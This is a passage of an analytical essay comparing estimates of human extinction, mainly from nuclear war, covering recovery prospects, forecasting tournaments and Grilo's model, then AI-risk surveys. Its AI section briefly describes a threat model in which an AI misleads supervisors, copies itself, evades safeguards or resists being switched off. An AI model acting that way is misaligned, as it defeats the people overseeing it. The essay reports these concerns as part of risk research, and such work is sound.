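She set *E* at 870,000 years, based on how long the genus *Homo* has existed, and calculated a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery. When she used 14,000 years, the most pessimistic value she considered, with her pessimistic recovery times, the chance was only 32% to 93%.

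The formula assumes that survivors would always rebuild given enough time, so it cannot rule out a permanent obstacle, such as a lack of fuel.

### Whether enough coal and oil remain

Britain industrialised with coal that miners could reach using simple tools, and people have since burned much of the easiest coal and oil. Rodriguez argues that plenty of coal is still close to the surface. In 2018 one open-pit mine in Wyoming, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons, twice as much as all of Britain produced in 1850. At roughly 5,000 kilowatt-hours per ton, that year's output would meet all the energy needs of about 12 million people living as Europeans do now.

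The Wyoming mine relies on enormous machines that need diesel, electricity and spare parts, and the state also contains some US missile silos. Australia is a better example because it has large coal deposits near the surface and is the country most likely to keep its harvests.

Other sources could replace some of the coal. A traditional windmill fitted with a generator has produced over 50,000 kilowatt-hours in a year, more than the 40,000 an average European uses. But making steel, bricks and cement takes a great deal of heat. Charcoal can provide it and is renewable, but growing the trees takes land. If a hectare of woodland yields as much energy each year as 2.5 tons of coal, replacing Britain's coal in 1850 would have taken about 200,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Great Britain. Land would be less of a problem after a collapse. A world of 80 million people would have about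 50 hectares of forest per person, if the forests survived the cold.

Oil matters less for a first recovery, since early industry used very little of it. During the world wars, many Europeans ran vehicles on gas made from wood. Some other materials would be harder to get now. Most of the easily reached volcanic sulphur is gone, for example, so survivors would have to make sulphuric acid from pyrite, a common mineral that takes more chemistry to process.

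Depleted fuel reserves would therefore probably slow a first recovery but not prevent it. Rodriguez was less confident that a civilisation could recover from many collapses, because each attempt would use up more of the remaining fuel. *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, makes the same argument about repeated setbacks. Continued mining could also change this conclusion, which MacAskill counts as a reason to leave easily reached coal in the ground.

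### Climate, later disasters and lost institutions

Soot from a war would mostly clear within about a decade, but the carbon dioxide already in the air would last far longer. This is the main reason Rodriguez now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than when she wrote her draft. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. Humans lived without farming for most of their history, apparently in part because the climate was too cold and unstable, so a bad climate can delay civilisation for a very long time.

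MacAskill was less worried about warming. Schliesser (2022), in *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, quotes him as writing that warming of seven to ten degrees would do enormous harm in the tropics, but that it is "hard to see how even this could lead directly to civilisational collapse". MacAskill is considering whether warming could bring down a modern society there, whereas Rodriguez is worried about people trying to start again without one. A war that ended industry in the next few decades would also end most emissions, probably long before the world had warmed by seven degrees.

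A second disaster could strike before the survivors had recovered. Natural disasters add little to the risk unless recovery is very slow. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated that the chance of extinction from natural causes is likely below one in 87,000 a year, which would come to at most about 1% over a thousand-year recovery. Weapons left over from the war, especially engineered diseases, may be more dangerous, but nobody has a good estimate of that risk.

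Ladish (2020), in *Update on civilizational collapse research*, argues that recovery from a collapse depends mainly on what states do, because individuals lack the resources and infrastructure, and that archives of knowledge help less. He also lists lasting radioactive contamination and persistent diseases as possible limits on how far survivors could rebuild. One reader of Rodriguez's draft worried that violent competition after a collapse would kill the people most inclined to read books and rebuild, and that birth rates might stay too low for the population to grow again.

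Survivors might also reject the technology that had ruined them. Rodriguez doubts this would last, because every group would have to reject that technology for good. If even one group returned to industry, it would gain a large advantage over its neighbours.

None of these obstacles looks permanent on present evidence. But the case for recovery is weaker than the case for survival, because recovery requires people to repeat something that has happened only once, and the estimates of how long it would take are mostly one researcher's guesses. MacAskill's confidence is not independent support, since he advised Rodriguez on the work and the foundation behind his book paid for her research.

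### How a war could make later dangers worse

A war could also do permanent damage without ending industry anywhere. Shulman argued this in 2024 in a comment on Grilo's post *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*. He agreed with Grilo that nuclear war was very unlikely to cause extinction directly, and thought Ord's estimate was too high. But he wrote that the question of direct extinction "misses most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons", which comes from their effect on other dangers.

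Shulman described several ways this could happen. A war that wrecked the present nuclear powers would disrupt international cooperation and could lead a state to release a secret biological arsenal when other countries were least able to respond. It could also determine who controls powerful AI. If a war between Russia and NATO destroyed the NATO economies and their supply of computer chips, China might dominate the world when such AI arrived, and one dictator's values could become permanent. None of this requires a severe nuclear winter, so the danger would remain even if low estimates of soot were correct.

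Grilo asked for evidence. He had already complained that people tend to turn to poorly understood dangers once the better understood ones prove small, and he said he would not be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war causing such a lock-in through AI this century was below one in 100 million. His complaint is a fair warning against arguments that nothing could refute, but it doesn't justify a number that low. A large war would change which countries were powerful, and it is hard to be almost certain that this would have no lasting effect.

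It is also hard to know whether some of the effects would raise or lower the risk. 80,000 Hours points out that survivors might become more careful, and that slower technological progress might give them more time to handle new threats. In its profile of nuclear war, it guesses that indirect effects are no more likely than direct ones to end in an existential catastrophe, a much lower share than Shulman's "most".

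The argument about political values is especially uncertain. MacAskill thinks today's level of democracy is partly luck, and higher than history would usually produce. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he expects people after a catastrophe to be less cooperative, less trusting and less open-minded about morality. *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds this too confident. In an AI-compiled list of 74 major civilisations, it found about four in which democracy seemed to have arisen independently (ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois and Tlaxcala in Mexico), which makes democracy rare but not a single accident.

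The same author expects existing democracies to survive disproportionately well. Boyd and Wilson's study of islands supports this, because the five countries that could still feed themselves in the worst case all have elected governments. But the war Shulman describes would destroy many of the largest democracies, and five island nations would have little power over the rest of the world.

The direction of the effect is clearer for cooperation and biological weapons. A large war would probably make governments trust each other less and make the use of biological weapons more likely. These effects support Shulman's view more strongly than predictions about culture do.

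### Objections to ranking risks by extinction

Some critics reject the ranking. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two existential risk researchers, argued that the field's dominant approach rests on moral assumptions most people do not share. They objected to definitions that combine human extinction with the failure to reach a technologically advanced future, and wanted researchers to study the two separately. They also thought the field paid too much attention to lists of separate hazards and too little to what makes societies vulnerable to all of them.

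The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* makes a similar complaint about longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. It objects that MacAskill treats nuclear war and climate change as minor setbacks, while longtermists regard an end to technological progress as little better than extinction. It says longtermists would consider it a catastrophe if people never advanced further, even if they lived in a peaceful, ecologically balanced world for hundreds of millions of years.

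If 80 million farmers and their descendants live good lives for a million years after a collapse, much of what people value has survived. This is a problem for anyone who counts a permanent collapse as equal to extinction. Someone who accepts that much would survive should rank extinction even further above collapse than Bostrom's definition does. Critics who want collapse taken more seriously therefore need a different argument, such as the suffering it would cause.

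The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group in Washington that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, has studied that harm. Its *Global Nuclear Effects* (Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams, 2025) warned that the use of a single nuclear weapon could disrupt markets, supply chains and digital networks around the world. In October 2026 the group published *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, by Nick Ritchie, a professor of international security at the University of York. According to the paper, countries have built their food, water, energy and financial systems for efficiency rather than resilience. Even a "limited" exchange could therefore cause one failure after another far from any explosion, and overwhelm governments when people needed them most.

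Ritchie's argument adds a route to collapse that does not depend on soot reaching the stratosphere. The famine study by Xia and her colleagues gives it some support, because the deaths from hunger in their smallest war came from the end of trade. The argument is much weaker as a case for permanent collapse, because financial panics and power failures can kill huge numbers of people without preventing later generations from rebuilding.

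Some existential risk researchers have moved towards the critics. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* asks why researchers should consider only drastic losses when smaller changes to the long-term future might matter more. In his 2025 essay, MacAskill wrote that it was "not at all obvious" that extinction-level threats should take priority over survivable catastrophes, partly because survivable ones are often far more likely.

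The usual reply to the critics is that the ranking compares dangers only by their risk of causing extinction. To use invented probabilities, suppose a war that kills five billion people has a 1% chance of happening, and some other danger has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. If only people alive today count, the war causes 50 million deaths on average and the other danger about 8 million. If Sagan's 500 trillion future people also count, the average loss from the other danger rises to 500 billion. A person can accept both calculations and still want governments to prevent the war.

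Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports doing much more to prevent catastrophes, so the case does not depend on longtermism. 80,000 Hours likewise considers nuclear war one of the world's most pressing problems even if it poses no existential risk, and estimates that a typical person has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war.

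The ranking still affects where money goes. 80,000 Hours recommends work on nuclear war but places it below its highest priorities, and both Shulman and Grilo think that donors concerned with future generations should generally favour work on AI. But these views are not the main reason nuclear work is short of private money. Philanthropic funding fell from about $50 million a year to about $35 million after the MacArthur Foundation, which was the largest donor but not an existential risk funder, decided in 2020 to leave the field.

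## How the judgments were turned into probabilities

In 1986, Thompson and Schneider dropped the claim of extinction as extremely improbable, but they gave no number. Numbers became common only after 2008, as existential risk researchers began to compare nuclear war with other dangers. The main published estimates are below. Several come from a list compiled by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT.

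| Estimate | Who gave it | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Experts at a conference on global catastrophic risks | Extinction from all nuclear wars | By 2100 | 1% |
| Oman, 2012 | One climate modeller | Extinction, if a war produces 150 Tg of soot | None given | 0.001–0.01% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Two researchers | Extinction, or a collapse into great suffering without recovery | By 2115 | 0.005% |
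| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe | By 2120 | 0.1% |
| Ladish, 2020 | One researcher | Extinction, if a full-scale war happens with existing weapons | None given | Below 1% |
| Aird, 2021 | An extrapolated median | Nuclear war's contribution to total existential risk | By 2100 | 1.58% |
| XPT, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | By 2100 | 0.074% |
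| XPT, 2022 | 13 nuclear experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | By 2100 | 0.55% |
| Grilo, 2024 | One researcher | Extinction | Any one year from 2025 to 2050 | 5.93 in a trillion |

These numbers describe different events. Oman and Ladish assumed that the war had already happened, so readers have to multiply their figures by the chance of such a war before comparing them with the rest. Grilo's figure covers a single year. If that risk stayed constant, it would add up to about one in two billion by 2100.

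Ord, Aird, and Pamlin and Armstrong counted permanent collapse as well as extinction, which should make their estimates higher than those of people who share their views but count only extinction. Yet Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate was the lowest of those covering roughly a century, at one two-hundredth of the Oxford survey's.

### Ord's one in a thousand

The estimate that other researchers repeat most often, about one in a thousand, comes from *The Precipice*. Ord thought a full-scale nuclear war this century was a real possibility but doubted that it would end humanity, partly because he expected places such as New Zealand to survive it. He did not go much lower because a nuclear winter could be worse than the climate models predict.

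Ord wrote that his estimates for each risk relied on knowledge and judgment beyond the arguments in the book. He did not reach his figure for nuclear war by multiplying the steps together. He meant the estimates to have the right order of magnitude, and warned that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. For nuclear war, that gives a range from about one in 300 to one in 3,000.

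If the chance of a full-scale nuclear war is 10%, a number chosen only for illustration, then Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 implies a 1% chance that such a war would end in extinction or permanent collapse. Ord did not say how much of the risk comes from each, so his figure for extinction alone could be several times lower.

### The 2022 tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts in various fields. Over four stages, they made forecasts, shared them in teams, argued and revised. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Such rewards work for questions that will be answered in a few years, but they can't do much for a question about extinction by 2100, because no one who predicted extinction could be rewarded if it happened.

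The catastrophe question asked for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Deaths in a nuclear winter counted if they would have been extremely unlikely without the weapons. The extinction question asked for the chance that the human population would fall below 5,000. The medians for 2100 are listed below, along with the extinction median divided by the catastrophe median.

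| Group | People | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinctions per catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |
| Nuclear experts | 13 | 8% | 0.55% | 1 in 15 |
| Experts in other fields | 44–45 | 8% | 0.19% | 1 in 42 |
| General existential risk experts | 14–15 | 7.24% | 0.7% | 1 in 10 |
| Public | 478 | 10% | 2% | 1 in 5 |

The figure for nuclear experts deserves little weight on its own. Only 13 experts answered, so the median of 0.55% is one person's answer, and inviting a few different people could have changed it a lot. The tournament's experts also came from the effective altruism community more often than its superforecasters did, so their answers may partly reflect the views of existential risk researchers, whose ranking they seem to confirm.

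The medians also don't show how far apart the forecasters were. Grilo's reanalysis left out the ten people who gave exactly zero and converted the other answers to annual risks. Converted back to totals for the period to 2100, the 5th percentile was about one in 140,000 and the 95th was about one in 25. Three people gave one in 100 billion or less, and the highest answer was 50%. Someone also gave 50% for extinction from natural causes, which is far above any risk consistent with the fossil record, so at least some of the extreme answers were probably careless. The average annual risk was 16 times the median, so it matters that the Institute reports medians.

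### What the forecasters disagreed about

The superforecasters and nuclear experts gave similar probabilities for the least severe outcome but differed more as the outcomes became worse. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030 at 4%, and the experts put it at 4.5%, though only four experts answered. The experts' median was twice the superforecasters' for a catastrophe by 2030 and 20 times as high for extinction by 2030.

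The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war, and the teams' written arguments support this. Some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. One team noted that much of the research came from people who had campaigned for arms control, but found it hard to tell whether the campaigning had led to the frightening models or the other way round. Those with low extinction estimates mostly relied on the familiar argument that people would survive in the Southern Hemisphere and in remote places.

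The teams also struggled to estimate the chance of war because there was no obvious base rate, meaning the frequency of similar past events. Most put the base rate of nuclear catastrophe at zero. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. Some of those who started from zero used the "rule of three", which says that if something has not happened in *n* tries, its chance per try is probably below 3/*n*. For 77 years, that gives an upper limit of about 3.9% a year, which would add up to about a 95% chance by 2100, so the rule excludes very little. Forecasters who put the chance by 2100 at 4% must have based that figure mostly on something else.

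The superforecasters' view of survival is even harder to trace. Dividing their median probability of nuclear extinction by their median for nuclear catastrophe gives only a rough idea of what any individual believed, but it suggests that they expected about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 to end in extinction. Although they were supposed to be the optimists, that is about 185 times Oman's highest figure, which was one in 10,000 for a war that would produce 150 Tg of soot. Many wars that kill a tenth of humanity would produce much less soot.

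Future weapons may explain part of the gap. The superforecasters' medians imply that one catastrophe in 500 ends in extinction by 2030, one in 183 by 2050, and one in 54 by 2100. The annual chance they gave for a catastrophe hardly changes, so they seem to have expected later wars to be deadlier, much as Shulman does. But a war before 2030 would use roughly the weapons that exist now, and one in 500 is still 20 times Oman's highest figure.

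The rest may come from the difficulty of expressing very small chances as numbers. The public's median for nuclear extinction was 1% by 2030 and also 1% by 2050, which taken literally means that twenty more years would add no risk. Most people who wrote 1% probably meant "very unlikely". Superforecasters have more practice with numbers, but practice on questions where the right answer is 3% or 30% may not help them distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million.

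### Grilo's 5.93 in a trillion

Grilo thought both the tournament and Ord had greatly overestimated the risk. He made two estimates of the annual chance of extinction, one by following the chain step by step, and combined them.

| Step | Grilo's figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon explodes as an act of war in a given year | 1.31% | A 29% forecast for the period before 2050 on Metaculus, a site that pools users' predictions |
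| The world then cannot produce enough food | 4.22% | A simulation |
| Nobody survives | 1 in a million | The typical lifespan of a mammal species |
| All three | 5.53 in 10 billion | The product |

For the second step, Grilo ran a million simulated wars. He again took the number of explosions from Metaculus, whose users gave an 11% chance of more than 1,000 explosions if any deadly explosion occurred. On average, 35% of the weapons hit cities. He then used the famine study by Xia and her colleagues to calculate that it would take about 84 Tg of soot to leave the world short of food even if people shared what they had equally, ate all the animal feed and wasted nothing at home.

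Whether a war reaches 84 Tg depends mostly on how much soot each kiloton produces, which Los Alamos and Toon's group dispute. Grilo derived one figure from each side's papers, and the two differ by a factor of 68. At the higher figure, about 320 average warheads on cities would be enough, while at the lower it would take about 22,000, more than the world has. He drew each simulated war's soot from a wide distribution fitted to both figures, so the 4.22% largely reflects uncertainty about soot.

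The third step is the weakest. A species that lasts a million years has, on average, a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in an ordinary year. Grilo applied that figure to a war after which the world can't feed itself, when extinction is presumably a good deal more likely. He argued that the figure seemed compatible with Oman's estimate, since 84 Tg is a milder case than 150 Tg, but some of his simulated wars would go far beyond 84 Tg. Replacing one in a million with Oman's highest figure makes the result 100 times larger, or roughly one in 700,000 for the whole period from 2025 to 2050, which is still tiny but much easier to defend.

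For his other estimate, Grilo used records of combatant deaths in past wars, including deaths from disease and hunger, and put the chance that a war would kill everyone at about one in 16 trillion a year. Nearly all of those wars involved weapons that could not have darkened the sky, so their death tolls provide little evidence about the effects of soot.

Grilo combined the two estimates by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which gave a result 93 times smaller than the step-by-step estimate. This choice is hard to justify if the two estimates are rival answers and either could be right. Someone who gives each a 50% chance of being right should take the ordinary average. Because the smaller estimate adds almost nothing, the average is about half the step-by-step estimate, or 47 times Grilo's result.

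The same arithmetic makes any estimate this small hard to defend. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.074% by 2100 is about one in 100,000 a year. If Grilo were 99.9% sure that they are wrong, the remaining 0.1% would by itself give an annual risk 1,600 times the one he published. To keep his estimate of 5.93 in a trillion, he has to be more than 99.9999% sure that they are wrong.

Grilo anticipated part of this. He agreed that people should distrust a model that gives such tiny risks, and that a model putting the chance of the 2009 recession at one in a trillion would obviously have missed something. But he answered that world output fell by only 0.7% that year, and that extinction is a far more extreme event. He also thought that factors nobody has considered could move the estimate down as easily as up. He was right about the direction, but an estimate of nearly zero can rise much further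 than it can fall. One reader replied that, with such errors in mind, the lowest reasonable figure was not much below the superforecasters'.

Grilo's calculation is more useful than its final estimate because he published each number he used. Readers can replace the numbers they doubt, which they can't do with Ord's estimate of one in a thousand or with a tournament median.

### Estimates of the war alone

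Other surveys have asked only how likely nuclear weapons are to be used. In 1997, 11 nuclear experts gave a median 29% chance that somebody would use them in combat by 2047. In 2005, 79 experts surveyed for US Senator Richard Lugar gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years.

In the largest such survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median expert said 5%, the median superforecaster said 1%, and a sample of the US public said 10%. The median participant spent nine hours on two rounds of questions and wrote about 4,200 words.

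They thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause, but spread the risk fairly evenly over five rivalries, including those between China and the United States and between India and Pakistan. The survey also asked how particular events would change the forecast.

| Event | Median expert's chance that it happens | Effect on the risk of ten million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict between Russia and NATO | 5% | Triples it |
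| Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 | 25% | Roughly doubles it |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons by 2030 | 25% | Raises it by half |

The median expert also thought that six policies together would halve the risk. The most popular was a secure communications network that would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states reach one another in a crisis. The experts expected it to cut the risk by 25% but gave it only a 15% chance of happening. According to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, which summarises an article based on the survey, respondents thought less of a promise never to use nuclear weapons first and of ending the US president's sole authority to launch them, though both ideas get much more public attention.

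Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, with a good number from South Asia but very few from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. So the survey provides little evidence of how people in Russia or China see the danger.

These are forecasts of nuclear war, not extinction. A war that killed ten million people would kill about one person in 800, and it might involve only a few cities and very little soot. Even if every such war produced 150 Tg of soot, multiplying the experts' 5% by Oman's highest figure would give a one in 200,000 chance of extinction by 2045, and the superforecasters' 1% would give one in a million. Experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of five on the chance of such a war, but the disagreement about what would follow it is much larger.

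The survey also allows a rough check of how consistent such forecasts are. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, or about 0.06% a year. In 2024, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of ten million deaths by 2045, or about 0.05% a year. Any war that kills 800 million people also kills ten million, so the risk of ten million deaths should be higher, probably by a wide margin. The two groups were not the same people and made their forecasts two years apart, but the mismatch still suggests that the wording of a question, or the choice of participants, can change the answer severalfold.

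### The Lancet Commission

The *Lancet* Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health presented its report, which lists 17 threats, in Berlin on 11 October 2026. According to *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026), the Commission described two of them, malicious AI and "nuclear conflict with nuclear famine", as having "extinction potential" before 2100. The Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely this century. It also left out mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, because nobody has made any and it was too early to put numbers on the danger.

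The Commission's language on the chance of nuclear extinction is nearly as open as the language used in 1983. At the launch, Natalia Kanem, one of its two chairs, spoke of a "non-zero risk of human extinction during this very century". According to *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026), the report calls the probability "much less than one" and gives outcomes ranging from no deaths, if there is no war, to fewer than 5,000 survivors. *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity's survival by 2100* (2026) describes an editorial published with the report, which warned that the harm could amount to an apocalypse.

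Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traced the Commission's figures, including its percentages for AI, to the 2022 tournament, so the forecasts behind them are four years old. The limit of 5,000 survivors also comes from the tournament. There, the superforecasters put nuclear extinction at 0.074% and the nuclear experts at 0.55%. Cribb presents the report as the first international scientific study to project the likelihood of human extinction this century, which is hard to accept because the tournament had already done so.

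Existential risk researchers rank AI well above nuclear war, whereas the Commission puts the two together at the top of its list. The Commission grouped them by asking whether a threat could plausibly cause extinction this century, and both pass that test. It did not produce new evidence that the two are close in probability.

The other 15 threats, which include obesity and air pollution, are on the list because each could destroy more than a billion years of healthy life by 2100. Nuclear war might have qualified in the same way. If each death means the loss of 40 healthy years (a rough assumption), a 4% chance of losing a tenth of humanity is an expected loss of about 1.3 billion years, and a 0.074% chance of losing everyone is an expected loss of about 0.24 billion. Most of the expected loss for people alive today therefore comes from wars that most of humanity would survive.

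The report also counts 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. Both concern the chance of war. If each close call had a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance that at least one would do so was 19%. At 10% each, it was 89%. Some of the tournament's teams had tried this method in 2022 and found that the answer depended on which incidents they counted and how dangerous they thought each had been.

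### Who had seen whose numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the tournament's estimates fall inside the range of earlier ones. This agreement is not reassuring, because the forecasters could see that range in the sources listed in the notes to the catastrophe question. The notes listed the Oxford survey, Pamlin and Armstrong, Ord, and an article in which Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours gave a 10% chance that nuclear war would kill a billion people by 2117 and a 1% chance that it would end civilisation.

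Todd's percentages match those in the Oxford survey, including the ones for nuclear terrorism, 1% for a billion deaths and 0.03% for the end of civilisation. He almost certainly took them from the survey and changed the end date. A forecaster who read the list would have seen what looked like two sources agreeing on 1%, though both figures probably came from the same 2008 conference.

That leaves three separate answers on the list: 0.005%, 0.1% and 1%. Their geometric mean is 0.079%, close to the superforecasters' median of 0.074%. Among all the forecasters who gave an answer above zero, the median is 0.1%, which is Ord's figure. Either match could be a coincidence, since people like round numbers and 0.1% is one. But such matches would also appear if forecasters with little other evidence started from the published figures and adjusted them. The forecasters then spent months reading one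 another's arguments before giving the final answers used for the published medians.

The later sources add less new evidence than their number suggests. The Commission reused the tournament's results. Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock worked on both the tournament and the 2024 survey, which Open Philanthropy funded. ÓhÉigeartaigh, reviewing the field in 2025, wrote that nuclear war "appears unlikely to bring about extinction directly" and gave no probability for it, although he quoted figures for asteroids and engineered diseases.

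Oman's and Grilo's estimates depend least on earlier forecasts of extinction, although Grilo checked his against Oman's. Both are far lower than the rest. Oman considered one kind of war and Grilo worked through the steps to extinction, while Ord and most of the tournament's forecasters gave an overall judgment. A step-by-step estimate leaves out any route to extinction that its author has not thought of, which is a good reason to raise the estimate. An overall judgment can allow for unknown routes, but a forecaster may also choose 0.1% simply because one in a million sounds too certain.

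## How estimates of AI catastrophe are made and how they differ

The argument that humanity would survive a nuclear war starts from things people can measure, such as how much the cold would reduce a wheat harvest. Estimates of the risk from AI have much less evidence to draw on, because they concern systems that nobody has built. Most are overall judgments, and people often use the same word for very different events.

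### Two routes from AI to catastrophe

Forecasters worry that an AI system might pursue aims its makers did not intend, and that people might be unable to stop it. Developers train AI systems instead of programming their goals directly, so they cannot be sure what a system will aim at in a new situation. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), such a system might, for example, mislead its human supervisors, copy itself, get around safeguards or prevent anyone from switching it off. The danger grows if AI begins to improve AI faster than people can follow.

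They also worry that people will use AI to build weapons, above all biological ones. ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) gives the example of criminals creating a disease that kills most of the world's population. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had blocked attempts to use them for research that could have led to biological weapons.

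Most estimates do not separate these two routes. The *Lancet* Commission listed only malicious use of AI as a threat, but the figures it took from the XPT (0.4% and 3%, according to Anderson) are for extinction caused by AI in general. The categories also overlap with other dangers. A disease designed with AI could count as a biological catastrophe or an AI one, and a nuclear war started by an AI system could count as a nuclear catastrophe or an AI one.

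### The main estimates

A few people have tried to build an estimate from parts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith got about 5% by multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities, as Grilo did for nuclear war. One XPT participant suspected that such chains tend to produce answers near 5% because people who can't picture a step give it a probability closer to 50%. Five steps at 55% each, for example, give about 5%. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, collected sets of events that an AI takeover might resemble, and found that AI gaining control over much of the world was far more likely than human extinction.

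Most published figures come from asking people directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to the XPT, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to find out why. The institute also runs LEAP, a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026.

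| Who answered | When | Event | Period | Median chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2120 | 10% (his own figure) |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | The same | By 2100 | 12% |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | The same | By 2100 | 3% |
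| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 100 years or no limit | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| Concerned experts in the follow-up project | After the XPT | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse from AI | By 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics in the same project | After the XPT | The same | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| 59 people at a summit of existential risk and AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | By 2100 | 25% |
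| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

Of these surveys, only the XPT asked about extinction alone. Most of the others also included outcomes in which people survive without control over their future. One person at the 2026 summit put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

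Ord's estimate of the existential risk from AI is a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war. He allowed that each estimate could be off by a factor of three. Even if his AI estimate were three times too high and his nuclear estimate three times too low, the risk from AI would still be about 11 times as large.

### How much the surveys can bear

Grace and her colleagues asked about extinction or similar disempowerment in three ways, each to a random group of researchers. The median estimate was 5% when the question was about AI advances in general, and 10% when it was only about people failing to control AI. These medians are inconsistent, since failing to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. But the two groups' answers differed only slightly, with 47% of the first group and 51% of the second giving at least 10%. Because people answer in round numbers, that small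 difference was enough to double the median.

About 15% of the researchers invited took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the method, accepts that people worried about AI were probably more eager to answer. However, respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%. This is good evidence that a worried minority did not produce the result, but it also means that many of the answers came from people who had barely considered the question. A 2019 survey had found a median of 2% for "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction.

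Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that attention to speculative futures distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as discrimination. This complaint is about priorities, and even if it is right, the survey could still be accurate about what researchers believe.

The XPT's participants disagreed much more about AI than about nuclear war. After leaving out those who answered zero, Grilo put the 5th percentile for AI extinction by 2100 at about one in a million and the 95th at 37%, a ratio of about 390,000 to 1. For nuclear extinction, the ratio was about 5,600 to 1.

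As with nuclear war, the forecasters could see earlier estimates in the notes to the question. Four of the seven estimates listed for AI were exactly 5%. One participant, who gave 22%, suspected that others treated Ord's 10% as the pessimists' answer and did not want to go above it. The public was even easier to influence. When the organisers asked for the chance of extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%, but when they asked for odds and gave examples of very rare events, the median was one in 15 million.

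The superforecasters' low figure partly reflects doubt that very capable AI will arrive soon. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that they expected it later than a well-known model implied, even when the model used their own forecasts of computing costs and spending. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, and 1% assuming advanced AI arrives by 2070. Timing explains only part of the disagreement, since 1% is still a third of the AI experts' 3%.

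LEAP dealt with this problem by asking about particular futures. In its slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even in the rapid scenario, LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe, which is lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, before most of the recent progress. The most likely reason is that the two groups of experts were chosen differently. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

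### Figures from the laboratories

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and his former employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and that his own estimate of the chance was over 10% within the next decade.

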